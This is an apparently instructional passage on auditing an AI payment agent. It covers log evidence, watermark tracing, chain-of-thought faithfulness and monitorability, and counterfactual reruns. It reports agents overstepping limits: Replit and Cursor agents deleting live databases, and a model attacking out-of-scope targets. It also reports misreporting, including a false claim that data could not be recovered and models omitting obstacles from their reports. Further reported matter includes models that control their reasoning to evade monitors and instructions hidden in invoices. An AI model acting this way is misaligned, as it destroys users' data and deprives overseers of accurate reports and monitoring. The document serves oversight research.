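Zhao argues that an auditor who cannot find a grant because the log was lost should not report a violation, since the grant may have existed. The company's failure to keep its records is a separate finding. Zhao invented the whole case for teaching and did not test the method on real audits, so it shows how the verdicts work but not how often auditors could reach them.

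### A confirmation is not a grant

The chat interface logged that a user named Alvarez agreed to the email that contradicts the claim. This confirmation does not satisfy P-7, which requires a grant from the authorization server, even though Alvarez probably did click the button.

The agent's own software wrote the confirmation, so if that software had a fault, or an attacker controlled it, the log could contain the same line even if nobody clicked. The line also might not identify what Alvarez agreed to. The authorization server, rather than the agent's software, writes the grant, which names a recipient and attachment that an auditor can compare with the email the gateway delivered.

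Zhao takes the principle that confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization" from a draft on agent identity. That draft replaced the IETF's *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, which a working group had adopted, so it has more standing than the individual drafts on audit records, but it is still unfinished.

A confirmation is a reason to ask Alvarez what happened, and it may matter when the company decides who was responsible. Grant G-903 is good evidence that somebody using employee E-117's account approved the exact payment for INV-2291, but it does not waive the call-back.

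### Why an agent's log cannot support its own claim

Zhao proves that no amount of care with the agent's log can establish that every email complied. The argument compares two possible histories of March:

1. In one, the agent sends emails A and B, both with valid grants, and logs both. The claim is true.
2. In the other, it also sends email C without a grant and leaves C out of its log. The claim is false.
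3. The log is identical in both histories, so any method that reads only the log must give the same verdict in both.
4. "Supported" would be wrong in the history with C, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the one without it. The only verdict that is never wrong is "undecidable".

Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints held by an outsider can't show which history occurred, because the agent signs the same two entries in both. The gateway's log can, because it contains C.

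The proof makes it much easier to contradict a claim than to support one. Suppose the company claims that every payment above €25,000 the agent made in May met PAY-4, version 3. INV-2291 is enough to contradict that claim, provided the call-back register and the log of waivers are complete. To support it, the company would have to check every such payment on the bank's list.

### When the second writer is not independent

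The proof depends on Zhao's assumptions that the team behind the agent does not control the gateway or the authorization server and cannot change their logs, that both accurately record whatever passes through them, and that an approval from a signed-in account comes from the account's owner.

A company could easily let one administrator edit both the agent's log and the server's. That person could then remove an email from one and invent a grant in the other, and the two records would still agree. Comparing them would catch ordinary software faults but not a dishonest administrator. Dai and colleagues dealt with this by obtaining a copy that the operator of their sandbox could not change. The model's provider had stored all 708 calls from one set of runs, and its copies matched the ledger exactly. For payments, the bank's records serve this purpose, because the company can't change them.

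A missing grant proves a violation only if the server kept every grant. If its log has gaps, a verdict of "contradicted" that relies on a missing grant has to change to "undecidable". If the agent can send email without going through the gateway, the records can't support the claim, because an email that contradicts it could be missing from all of them. If employees share accounts, a grant shows which account approved the payment but not which person did.

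Zhao also assumes that the agent's side may omit an action but never records one that did not happen. Dai and colleagues showed that a harness can do both. For instance, a faulty harness might log one payment twice, making it look as though the agent paid the invoice twice. A finding against the agent is therefore safer if it rests on the bank's record of the payment.

### Recovering who wrote what

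Sometimes the logs are gone and only the agents' text survives, for example in a report that somebody pasted into an email. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, developed the hidden signal that can help identify which of several agents wrote each part. They call the method implicit execution tracing, and it works as follows:

1. Each agent gets a secret key, and an auditor keeps a list of the keys.
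2. Before a model picks its next token, it gives every candidate a score. The software raises some scores slightly and lowers others in a pattern that depends on the agent's key and the preceding tokens.
3. No single word reveals anything, but over a long passage the agent picks the favoured tokens a little more often than chance would predict.
4. The auditor slides a window along the text and, for each key, averages how well the tokens inside it fit that key's pattern.
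5. Where the best-fitting key changes, the auditor marks a boundary between two agents.

Using the signal identified the right agent for 82% to 87% of tokens, compared with at most about 32% for language models that guessed from the text alone. Much of the benefit seems to come from having any keyed signal, since an older watermarking method reached 83% to 84% with four agents, though it fell further behind with six. The signal did not measurably reduce accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems.

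The much lower figure of 22% to 24% for text without names comes from the harder task of identifying which agent caused a failure. Even with names, the same procedures identified the correct agent only 33% to 54% of the time.

The method works only if the company set it up beforehand, and it assumes that the agents cooperate. It does not defend against someone who forges or removes the signal, and heavy rewriting gradually destroys it. A company that rents a model through a provider may be unable to adjust the token scores. Most importantly for payments, the method can embed the signal only where the model can choose between words, so it cannot mark an account number.

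If the harness lost its whole log for 12 May, an auditor could still find from other systems that the payment of INV-2291 broke PAY-4. The bank would show the €48,200 payment, and the supplier record would show the change of account. The authorization server would show the grant and no waiver, and the register would show no call-back. The auditor would lose the prompt, the documents the agent read and the reason it gave, because only the harness had recorded them.

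## Whether reasoning written before an action produced it

At 10:41:06, the harness logged the agent's stated reason for paying INV-2291, and one second later it logged the payment call. Many audit schemes treat text logged just before a call as the reason for the call, and the upper two tiers of the FINOS guidance call for companies to store it. The order rules out a reason made up after the payment, but it doesn't show that the text led to the payment.

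### Two routes to the same payment

Many models write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A language model produces one token at a time and computes each token from all the tokens before it. When it writes the payment call, the earlier tokens include both its own reasoning and the whole prompt, which contains the invoice, the purchase order and PAY-4.

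The invoice could therefore lead to the payment in two ways that would look the same in the log. It could cause the model to write reasoning that then causes the payment call. Or something in the prompt, such as the word "urgent", could cause the call directly, while the model also writes a sensible sentence about purchase orders that has no effect on the call.

Some tasks require a model to use its written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that in a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, any long enough series of thinking steps has to pass through the written text, because the model can do only so much computation in sequence for each token. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The text must then contain information that the model uses, although people may not be able to understand it.

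This argument is weakest for simple decisions. Comparing an invoice with two documents takes few steps, and a current model could probably do it without writing out its reasoning.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason reflects what produced the action. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict or detect behaviour from a model's written reasoning, so it depends on the observer as well as the text.

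Reasoning can be monitorable without being faithful. If an agent tends to write "long-standing partner" shortly before it pays without a call-back, a program that searches for that phrase would catch many of the bad payments, even if the phrase has no effect on them.

In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) give modest evidence that a reasoning step described in a model's text played a part in its verdict. They had DeepSeek-14B, an open-weight model, look for security flaws in code, and they suppressed a pattern in its internal activity that accompanied the step of identifying a flaw. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns.

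Li and colleagues then used three OpenAI models to judge whether each analysis was correct. The judges received the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. Their joint verdict was right for 42% of the analyses, whereas calling every analysis correct would have been right for 53%. In one case, all three judges accepted DeepSeek's claim that certain characters would make a program overflow its memory, but human reviewers rejected the claim as technically wrong.

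In a second study, a monitor correctly identified which of a model's answers had changed after a hint from an authority. Seven analyses of the model's internal activity failed to isolate a compact mechanism for the change, so whether the reasoning was faithful remained unverified. A simple rule based only on the final answers did as well as the monitor, so the reasoning may have added nothing.

A company that uses an agent's reasoning to flag bad payments needs that reasoning to be monitorable. If the company records the same text as the cause of a payment, it needs the text to be faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the payment. Success at catching bad payments is not evidence that the text is faithful.

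### Planting a cue

The best-known test of faithfulness has three steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that favours a particular answer, such as a hint in the user's message.
3. If the answer changes to match the cue, check whether the reasoning mentions the cue.

Turpin and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that a model's explanation can omit the features that drove its decision. According to *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that models' reasoning mentioned the hints they had used in fewer than 20% of cases. The 2023 and 2025 studies tested models that companies have since largely replaced.

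These hints usually came in the user's message, whereas an accounts-payable agent gets most of its information from tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies ...*, tested whether this difference matters. They gave 15 open-weight models scenarios, such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees, and a cue about the user's preferences, such as that the user is conservative. They put the same text either in the user's message or in a tool result. The cue was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

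Gema and colleagues set a stricter standard than a mention of the cue. The reasoning had to record a decision to tailor the answer to it. They then calculated how often a model followed a cue without recording that decision:

undisclosed share = (share of answers that follow the cue) × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision)

For example, if a model follows the cue half the time and records that decision in 40% of those cases, its undisclosed share is 30% (0.5 × 0.6).

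Answers followed the cue in 43% to 58% of cases, depending on how the researchers presented it. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from a user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points depending on the model. The models also disclosed less when they had to infer the preference from raw material. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between user messages and tools by at most 7 points. Asking them to name the source of relevant information narrowed the gap for seven models, but sometimes only because they disclosed cues in the user's message less often.

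A language model judged the reasoning. A second judge confirmed the main pattern but gave higher disclosure rates for every model, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The cues were about a user's opinions, and models might treat a fact about a supplier differently. Still, a company that wants to know whether the word "urgent" sways its agent should put the word in an invoice that the agent retrieves, because putting it in the employee's request could make the reasoning look more open than it usually is.

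The cue test shows that reasoning is incomplete when the cue changes the action and the reasoning never mentions it. When the reasoning does mention the cue, it still may not have led to the action, and Gema and colleagues state that their measure doesn't test whether it did. The test also covers only the cues that somebody thought to plant.

### Editing the reasoning

A researcher can test whether the written reasoning affects the action by stopping the model before it acts, changing or deleting part of the reasoning, and letting it continue. Suppose the agent has written that the goods receipt covers the whole order, and the researcher changes this to "a tenth of the order". If the agent then holds a payment it would otherwise have made, the sentence influenced its decision.

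The same model can act differently on two identical runs, so one changed result in a single pair of runs could be chance. The researcher therefore also needs a baseline. If the agent pays in 95 of 100 runs with the original text and in 60 of 100 with the edited text, the edit made a difference of about 35 percentage points. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released a filter with *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that makes such tests less sensitive to cases dominated by noise.

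An unchanged action is harder to interpret, and Khanzadeh (2026) reads too much into it in *Project Ariadne*. He had an agent based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answer questions on general knowledge, science and mathematics. He then replaced the first step of its reasoning with a contradictory one, let it write the remaining steps and had another model compare the new final answer with the original. The answer stayed nearly the same in 23 of 30 cases. Khanzadeh concludes that the reasoning was "Reasoning Theater" and that knowledge already stored in the model determined the answers.

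Yet Khanzadeh also reports that the agent often noticed the contradiction in a later step and returned to its original view. An agent that corrects a false statement in its reasoning may well be using that reasoning. In one case, the planted step denied that humans cause global warming, and the agent still gave almost the same answer as before. A well-informed agent should do that, but so would an agent that ignored its reasoning entirely, so the result doesn't show whether the agent used its reasoning.

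A better test would check whether later steps mention the error, then either remove the correction or make the agent answer immediately after the false step. It would also change something the agent cannot recall or look up again, such as an intermediate result in a long calculation. Khanzadeh's results suggest this too, since the answer stayed the same despite the planted error in only 20% of the mathematics cases.

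It is also unclear how many runs produced the paper's figures. The paper describes a set of 500 questions but an audit of 30 reasoning traces. It reports unchanged answers in 92% of general knowledge cases, 96% of science cases and 20% of mathematics cases. These rates cannot all come from 30 traces, because even allowing for rounding they require at least 12, 23 and 5 traces respectively, or 40 in total.

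### Acting with and without reasoning

Another approach is to remove the reasoning. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, compared the action an agent chose after writing its reasoning with the action it chose immediately. To get the immediate action, they began the model's response with the marker that introduces an action, so that it could not write any reasoning first. They made the comparison at successive stages of training, on simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and tasks that require calls to software tools.

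Training on examples with written reasoning improved the actions that agents chose both with and without reasoning. Actions chosen after reasoning remained better, but their advantage did not grow, even on tasks that the agents had not seen in training. As training went on, the agents also chose the same action with and without reasoning more often. GPT-5.4 judged which action was better in some comparisons, and people agreed with 93 of the 100 judgements that the researchers checked.

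Liu and colleagues then replaced the agent's reasoning with a randomly chosen passage that supported a different action. The more training an agent had received, the more often it kept the action that the prompt alone would have produced. The researchers also measured attention, the weight that a model gives to earlier tokens when it computes the next one. When the agent chose an action, nearly 80% of its attention fell on the prompt, partly because the prompt is much longer than the reasoning. Attention is also at best an indirect sign of influence.

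The study makes it much less safe to assume that an agent's reasoning decides its next tool call, but it doesn't show that the reasoning is useless. Like Khanzadeh's agent, a trained agent that disregards a passage from an unrelated situation may be showing good judgement. And an agent that would have chosen the same action without reasoning may still have relied on the reasoning when it was there, because the comparison shows only whether the reasoning was necessary for the action, not whether it contributed.

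For INV-2291, the company could run the decision on a copy of its systems 100 times with written reasoning and 100 times without it. If the agent paid 97 times with reasoning and 95 times without it, the company would have no good basis for recording the logged text as the reason for the payment. If the agent paid 40 times with reasoning and 95 times without it, writing out the steps affects how it handles such invoices. The company would still have to edit individual sentences to learn which ones mattered.

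### Reasoning that names a risk

An agent can also write a good reason not to act and then act anyway. Cartagena and Teixeira tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in simulated workplaces such as finance and pharmaceuticals, with fake tools and data that included planted personal details. Most requests were for something forbidden, often with a trick to get around the model's refusals. The tests produced 17,420 usable runs.

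The study's main measure counts runs in which the model attempted a forbidden tool call but refused the request in its text. Even when the system prompt told the models to check that an action was authorised before calling any tool, the researchers found 219 such runs, with at least one from every model. They describe the refusal and the call as simultaneous, but they score the first message after all the tool calls have finished. In some runs, the model may therefore have retrieved the forbidden data and then declined to pass it on. That is still a violation, but it doesn't show that the model refused and acted at the same time.

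A separate measure, "risk-acknowledged departure", counts runs in which the model's reasoning contains explicit language about risk and the model attempts a forbidden call anyway. Cartagena and Teixeira could apply it only to the DeepSeek and Claude models, because the others did not expose their reasoning. They treat the measure as exploratory. They searched for ten word patterns, which would miss a risk described in other terms. The measure also can't show whether the model ignored the risk it had raised or wrongly dismissed it.

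Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* describes a more recent example. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, on simulated security tasks with a stated scope. Astra completed an attack on targets outside that scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. According to the institute, Astra often identified the scope in its reasoning before exceeding it. The behaviour became much less common when the instructions stated that anything not listed was out of scope.

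If the agent's reasoning about INV-2291 had included the sentence "PAY-4 requires a call-back", an auditor could conclude that the rule had reached the model, which the saved prompt already shows. The sentence would have been a strong reason to hold the payment, though not evidence that the agent followed the rule. A harness could refer any payment to a person if the reasoning mentions a missing document, and this would work whether or not the mention influenced the agent.

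### The case for keeping the reasoning

OpenAI makes a broader version of this argument. Its 2025 post *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* claims that monitoring a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. The research behind it, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores this with a simple product:

score = (share of bad cases that the monitor flags) × (share of good cases that it clears)

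A monitor that flags 80% of improper payments and clears 90% of proper ones scores 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9). One that flags every payment scores 0, because it clears none of the proper ones. A company can test whether stored reasoning is worth having by comparing the score of a monitor given only the tool calls with the score of one also given the reasoning.

During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its reasoning monitor would probably have caught this if it had been running. That is the company's own judgement after the event, but it is plausible. Reasoning can also give an auditor leads. For example, it might mention an instruction hidden in an invoice, which the auditor could then confirm in the saved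 copy of the invoice.

Written reasoning is a more useful warning sign in some models than in others, and its usefulness appears to be falling. In March 2026 OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, a reassuring result because a model that cannot easily change how it reasons is less able to conceal anything. Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, had more control over its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. In one set of tests where researchers told models to change how they wrote their reasoning, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%, according to Financial Express.

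OpenAI's findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to avoid detection, which a finance department would not normally do. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. So the model may behave better while observers learn less from its reasoning. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the reasoning.

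*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published by OpenAI researchers in November 2026, examines why this is happening by measuring how well models perform without writing any reasoning and how well they can control the reasoning they write. Better initial training and some changes in architecture improved performance without reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, and training on text from other models could increase control. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable. Inc. Russia reports that in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at avoiding monitors.

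The trend continues with a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as reporting that this model is harder to monitor than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. OpenAI also found that its two new models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. The second finding could matter more to a company that pays invoices, because a missing call-back is an obstacle that a report should mention.

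Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes extra training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output, which improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. The reward makes the reasoning a better predictor of what the model does. That is useful for an alarm but doesn't establish that the reasoning causes the action. Customers may also be able to choose a model that is easier to monitor. Inc. Russia reports an earlier OpenAI finding that a smaller model with long reasoning can sometimes match a larger one with short reasoning. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing, which could be worth paying for if it handles a few hundred large payments a month.

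### Hidden and summarised reasoning

All these tests require the company to have the reasoning. Li and colleagues distinguish four levels of access, and the level determines which tests are possible.

| What the company can see | What it contains | What the company can test |
|---|---|---|
| Internal computation | The model's activity as it runs | Whether suppressing part of that activity changes the action |
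| Raw reasoning | The text the model wrote before it acted | Whether the text mentions a planted cue, and whether edits to it change the action |
| Processed reasoning | A summary or filtered version | Whether the summary mentions a planted cue |
| Explanation for users | Text written for a screen or report | Whether the explanation mentions a planted cue |

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can save the raw reasoning. If a provider runs the model and withholds the raw reasoning, the customer may receive only a summary, an explanation written for users, or sometimes no reasoning at all. Davies and Bearman give two reasons for withholding it: competitors could use the text to train their own models, and it sometimes contains dangerous information. Both reasons are legitimate, but withholding the reasoning leaves the customer with a record it cannot fully check.

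Li and colleagues warn that a summary may remove signs of doubt and changes of mind, and may make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. They did not measure how often this happens. Suppose the raw text about INV-2291 read "PAY-4 may need a call-back here, not sure whether the bank details are new, but the invoice is due today". A summary could turn this into "Reviewed the payment requirements and confirmed the order and receipt". The auditor would then miss the most useful sentence in the log. The summary would also be a poor basis for a cue test, because if it didn't mention the cue, either the model or the summariser could have left it out.

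The record of INV-2291 lists the model as the author of the stated reason. That would be wrong if the text were a summary written by a separate program, so the record should also indicate whether the text is the model's own or a summary.

Davies and Bearman recommend that developers give qualified outsiders access to raw reasoning. They also propose five things for developers to disclose, including how faithful a model's reasoning is and how much it helps a monitor. They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each reported some of the five but not all. A company choosing a model for payments can ask its provider for the missing figures, although most published figures come from the developers' own private tests.

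A customer who can't see the agent's reasoning can still test a suspected cause, such as the word "urgent", by replaying payments with and without it. The test needs only the inputs and the resulting tool calls, which the company's own harness already records.

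## Explaining a decision after the fact

By the time an auditor examines the payment of INV-2291 on 20 May, the run is long over. The auditor could ask the agent why it paid, ask another model to read the log, replay the run, run it again with something changed, or inspect the model's internal computation. These methods differ greatly in the resources they require and in what they can establish.

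### Asking the agent

When someone types "Why did you pay INV-2291?", the harness builds a new prompt from the question and whatever it still has of the 12 May conversation. The model then generates a new answer from that prompt. It can't look up a stored reason, because the run left only its records. If the harness has since shortened the conversation to save space, or the company has moved to a newer model, the answer comes from a different version of the conversation or a different model than the payment did.

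The answer could still be connected to the cause of the decision, because a model that rereads exactly the same text repeats much of the same computation and might draw on it. But the model could also write a sensible answer from the text of the log alone, so a sensible answer isn't evidence that it drew on that computation.

*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) gives an unusually clear example of reasons written to fit an action. Groups of agents, all based on the small open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B, decided whether to escalate a security alert to a person or dismiss it. Each agent wrote an action and a one-sentence reason, but the researchers' software picked an action at random instead of using the written one, with probabilities calculated from the model's output. If the probability of dismissal was 60%, the software would choose escalation 40% of the time,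 even when the model had written a reason for dismissing.

The software discarded the reason when it contradicted the chosen action. This happened in 27.2% of the 92,874 decisions in runs where agents could read one another's reasons. The model wrote a new reason to fit the action in 11.0% of all decisions, and the other 16.2% were left without a reason.

In about 10,000 cases, the model argued for one action and then wrote a reason for the opposite one because a random number had selected it. Magistrali and Shani call the new reasons post hoc justifications. Their method caused the mismatch, and software doesn't normally choose an accounts-payable agent's actions this way. But ordinary agents also depend on random draws. If a model is almost evenly split between paying and holding an invoice, a random draw determines which it does, and a later explanation is unlikely to include that fact.

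Asking the agent to explain its decision is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and can provide leads. The auditor should ask for things that can be checked, such as which document contained the account number. Asking the same question in ten separate sessions also helps. If the answers give four incompatible reasons, most of those reasons must be wrong. If all ten answers agree, the model is consistent but could still be wrong.

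### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, an AI coding platform, when its agent deleted his live database. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that this happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. When pressed, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and "made a catastrophic error in judgment", according to Tom's Hardware. It also claimed that recovery was impossible, SFist (2025) reports. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and got his data back, according to the software blogger Vanlightly. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, described a rollback feature that covers database changes.

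The claims in the agent's account varied widely in reliability. An auditor could confirm from the database's log that the agent ran the commands, and from Lemkin's instructions that it had no permission. The claim about recovery was false, and Lemkin could have lost his data if he had believed it. Nobody can use the record to check the claim that the agent "panicked". People often say they panicked when they apologise for a serious mistake, so a model trained on human text might write the same regardless of what caused the deletion.

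A similar case occurred on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. A coding agent in the programming tool Cursor, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a start-up. When PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, asked for an explanation, the agent wrote a confession listing the safety rules it had broken.

Railway, the company that hosted the database, published its own account, which is a better source for what happened. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete a storage volume. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway's API deleted the volume immediately, although its website delayed deletions by 48 hours. Railway later recovered the data and added the delay to the API.

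Railway's account is more useful than the agent's confession for preventing another deletion. In the confession, the agent said it had rules and broke them. Railway's account identifies two controls, a narrower token and a delay, that could have limited the damage whatever the agent's reasons. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that Crane also emphasized the surrounding systems more than the model's decision.

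Railway has its own interests, and the article promotes its safer products. The article also goes beyond what a hosting company can know when Abdelwahab writes that the agent decided deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. Railway's records could show the request and the token, but a claim about the agent's reasoning has to come from the agent's log or from what the agent said afterwards.

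### Asking another model to read the log

A second model that took no part in the payment could explain it instead, and might seem more objective. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) tested this arrangement with an agent that tracks German electricity demand and adjusts generation. At each step, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or Gemini received the latest reading, the agent's estimates and its action, and wrote one sentence to explain the action. The agent isn't a language model and keeps an explicit numerical estimate of demand, so the researchers could compare the explanations with what it had computed.

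In the first test, the researchers added 600 megawatts to ten readings in a row, which shifted the agent's estimate by up to 490 megawatts. None of the 30 explanations flagged a problem. GPT-4o called one increase in generation "a routine response to a near-term demand uptick". The shift was only about 0.9% of the grid's capacity, and Raval and colleagues acknowledge that a simple statistical detector might have missed it too.

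The second test used 20 steps per model. At each step, the agent had adjusted generation in the wrong direction, although its own planner rated an action in the other direction more highly. GPT-4o and Claude justified the agent's action in 16 of 20 cases, and Gemini did so in 19. The researchers asked the models why the agent had chosen the action, which implies that it had a good reason, and discouraged them from discussing the numbers. The high rates may therefore be due to the prompt as much as to poor judgement. The models are also old, and the researchers can't say exactly how they selected the 20 cases.

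A company could easily write the same kind of prompt, such as "Explain why the agent paid INV-2291". It would be better to ask whether the log contains every document PAY-4 requires and, if not, which ones are missing. Raval and colleagues suggest similar changes to their prompt but did not test them.

They also found that text in a data label could steer the explanations and get all three models to reveal other parts of their prompts. They describe this result as a qualitative survey, but it is still a reason for caution. An instruction hidden in an invoice could mislead both the agent that pays it and the model that later explains the payment.

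Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, asked a model narrower questions. The model read logs of agent runs, including some on τ-bench's airline tasks, and judged whether the agent had committed certain faults, such as using a tool incorrectly, without knowing whether the run had succeeded. One fault, losing track of the state of the task, was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. The researchers claim that this fault "reduces success probability by 49%", but the comparison shows only an association, and difficult tasks might cause both the fault and the failure. Such a checklist can direct an auditor to the part of a log where something went wrong, but it doesn't explain why the agent made the mistake.

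### Replaying stored outputs

People use "replay" for two operations. In one, software passes the recorded model and tool outputs through the harness again in the same order, without calling the model. In the other, the company sends the old prompt to the model again and gets new output.

Akka's *How do you reconstruct what an agent knew when it decided?* describes a version of the first operation. Akka sells software that logs every change to an agent's state. Reapplying those changes up to a chosen moment rebuilds the agent's state at that point. For INV-2291, the auditor could stop just before the payment call and see the exact prompt, which contained PAY-4 but not the date the bank details changed. The auditor could also check whether harness 7.1 turns the model's recorded text into this payment call. If the harness produced a different account number, the fault would be in the harness,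 not the model.

Akka claims that the rebuilt state is exact and includes "the parts nobody thought to log". This can be true only of details that follow from the recorded changes. If the log doesn't contain the result of a tool call, replay can't restore it.

Replaying stored outputs should lead to the same payment every time, because the model's decision is one of those outputs. Replaying them therefore can't show why the model produced the payment call or how likely it was to do so.

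### Running the model again

To learn how likely the payment was, the company has to call the model again, and the second run may differ from the first even with an identical prompt. One cause is sampling. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and software usually picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls how much the choice varies, and at zero the software always takes the most probable token. The company can also fix the seed, the number that determines the software's random draws. But in some of Magistrali and Shani's experiments, several requests took draws from one shared series in whatever order they finished, so the same seed did not guarantee the same run.

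Another cause is rounding. Computers store most fractions only approximately, so the order of additions can affect the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A language model performs billions of additions, and a server may group them differently depending on its hardware and on how many other requests it is handling. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one ranks highest, and the text may diverge from there, even at a temperature of zero.

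Rounding differences are sometimes avoidable. In one setup, Magistrali and Shani got identical text and probabilities whenever they repeated a prompt, though they warn that this applies only to the configuration they tested. A company can aim for the same if it runs an open-weight model on its own computers, but if it rents a model, it usually can't control how the provider's servers process its requests.

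The model that made the decision may also be gone. Raval and colleagues point out that closed models change without notice, so a later run under the same model name is not strictly a replication. The company should therefore test the payment of INV-2291 soon, while the recorded release is still available.

The tools have to return their stored results from 12 May as well, because an agent that reads the live systems on 20 May would find the invoice already paid. If the agent had read messages from other agents, the rerun would need those too. Magistrali and Shani found two alerts whose probability of dismissal differed by about 4 percentage points when an agent worked alone. In groups of 12 agents that could see one another's earlier choices, the gap was 28 points in the opposite direction.

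To find the cause of the payment, an auditor can run the same decision many times and count how often the agent pays. This is more informative than an exact copy of the original run, which would repeat the payment without showing which input mattered.

### Removing the word "urgent"

Suppose the stored copy of INV-2291 includes the supplier's covering email, which describes the payment as urgent. The auditor suspects that the word "urgent" influenced the agent, and reruns the decision 80 times on a copy of the company's systems, 40 times with the original email and 40 times with that word removed. Everything else stays the same, and the two versions run in random order. A run counts as a payment if the agent tries to send €48,200 to the account ending 7731.

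With the word, the agent pays in 34 of 40 runs (85%). Without it, the agent pays in 12 of 40 (30%). The effect and its 95% interval are:

effect = 0.85 − 0.30 = 0.55

interval = 0.55 ± 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 40 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 40) = 0.55 ± 0.18, or about 0.37 to 0.73

This is strong evidence that the word makes the agent more likely to pay this invoice. The developers should fix that, but filtering the word out of emails would not be enough. When the word was absent, the agent still paid in 12 of 40 runs, each time without a call-back.

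The result doesn't explain how the word has its effect. The model may tend to skip checks when it reads about a deadline, or deleting the word may have made the sentence sound odd. The auditor could investigate by replacing "urgent" with a neutral word or expressing the urgency differently.

The evidence against this word is weaker if the auditor found it by testing many words. Among 20 words that had no effect, one would on average appear to matter at this level of confidence. An auditor who tests many possible causes should therefore check any striking result with new runs.

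### What the test says about this payment

The test measures how the system tends to behave, but the auditor may also want to know whether the actual payment on 12 May would have happened without the word. Some of the 34 payments in the test would probably have happened without it, and the same could be true of the actual payment.

The computer scientists Jin Tian and Judea Pearl showed how to limit the possible answers. Let *p* be the probability that a payment depended on the word, meaning that the agent paid with the word but would not have paid without it. Then:

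(0.85 − 0.30) / 0.85 ≤ *p* ≤ (1 − 0.30) / 0.85

so *p* is between about 0.65 and 0.82. (In general, the lower limit can't be less than 0 or the upper limit more than 1.)

The limits arise because the test doesn't measure how often the agent would pay both with the word and without it. Suppose 100 sets of random draws each determine what the agent would do in both cases. The test results suggest that it would pay in 85 of them with the word and in 30 without it. The table shows the smallest and largest possible overlap between these two groups.

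| What the agent would do | If the word never prevents a payment | If the word prevents as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Pay with or without the word | 30 | 15 |
| Pay only with the word | 55 | 70 |
| Pay only without the word | 0 | 15 |
| Pay in neither case | 15 | 0 |
| Share of payments that depend on the word | 55 of 85 (0.65) | 70 of 85 (0.82) |

Fraudsters often write "urgent", so the word might occasionally make the agent suspicious and prevent a payment. If the auditor could be sure that this never happens, the answer would be 0.65.

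The calculation relies on several assumptions:

- The test reproduces the system as it was on 12 May, including the model, the harness and the documents.
- The original run was an ordinary one, with random draws like those in the test.
- Only the word differed between the two sets of runs, and no run affected another.
- The true payment rates are exactly 85% and 30%.

The last assumption is certainly too strong with only 40 runs of each version. If the auditor allows for chance, the 95% interval for the lower limit alone runs from about 0.42 to 0.78. With 400 runs of each version and the same proportions, the interval would narrow to about 0.59 to 0.70. But more runs would not close the gap between 0.65 and 0.82, because the auditor still could not tell how the two groups overlap.

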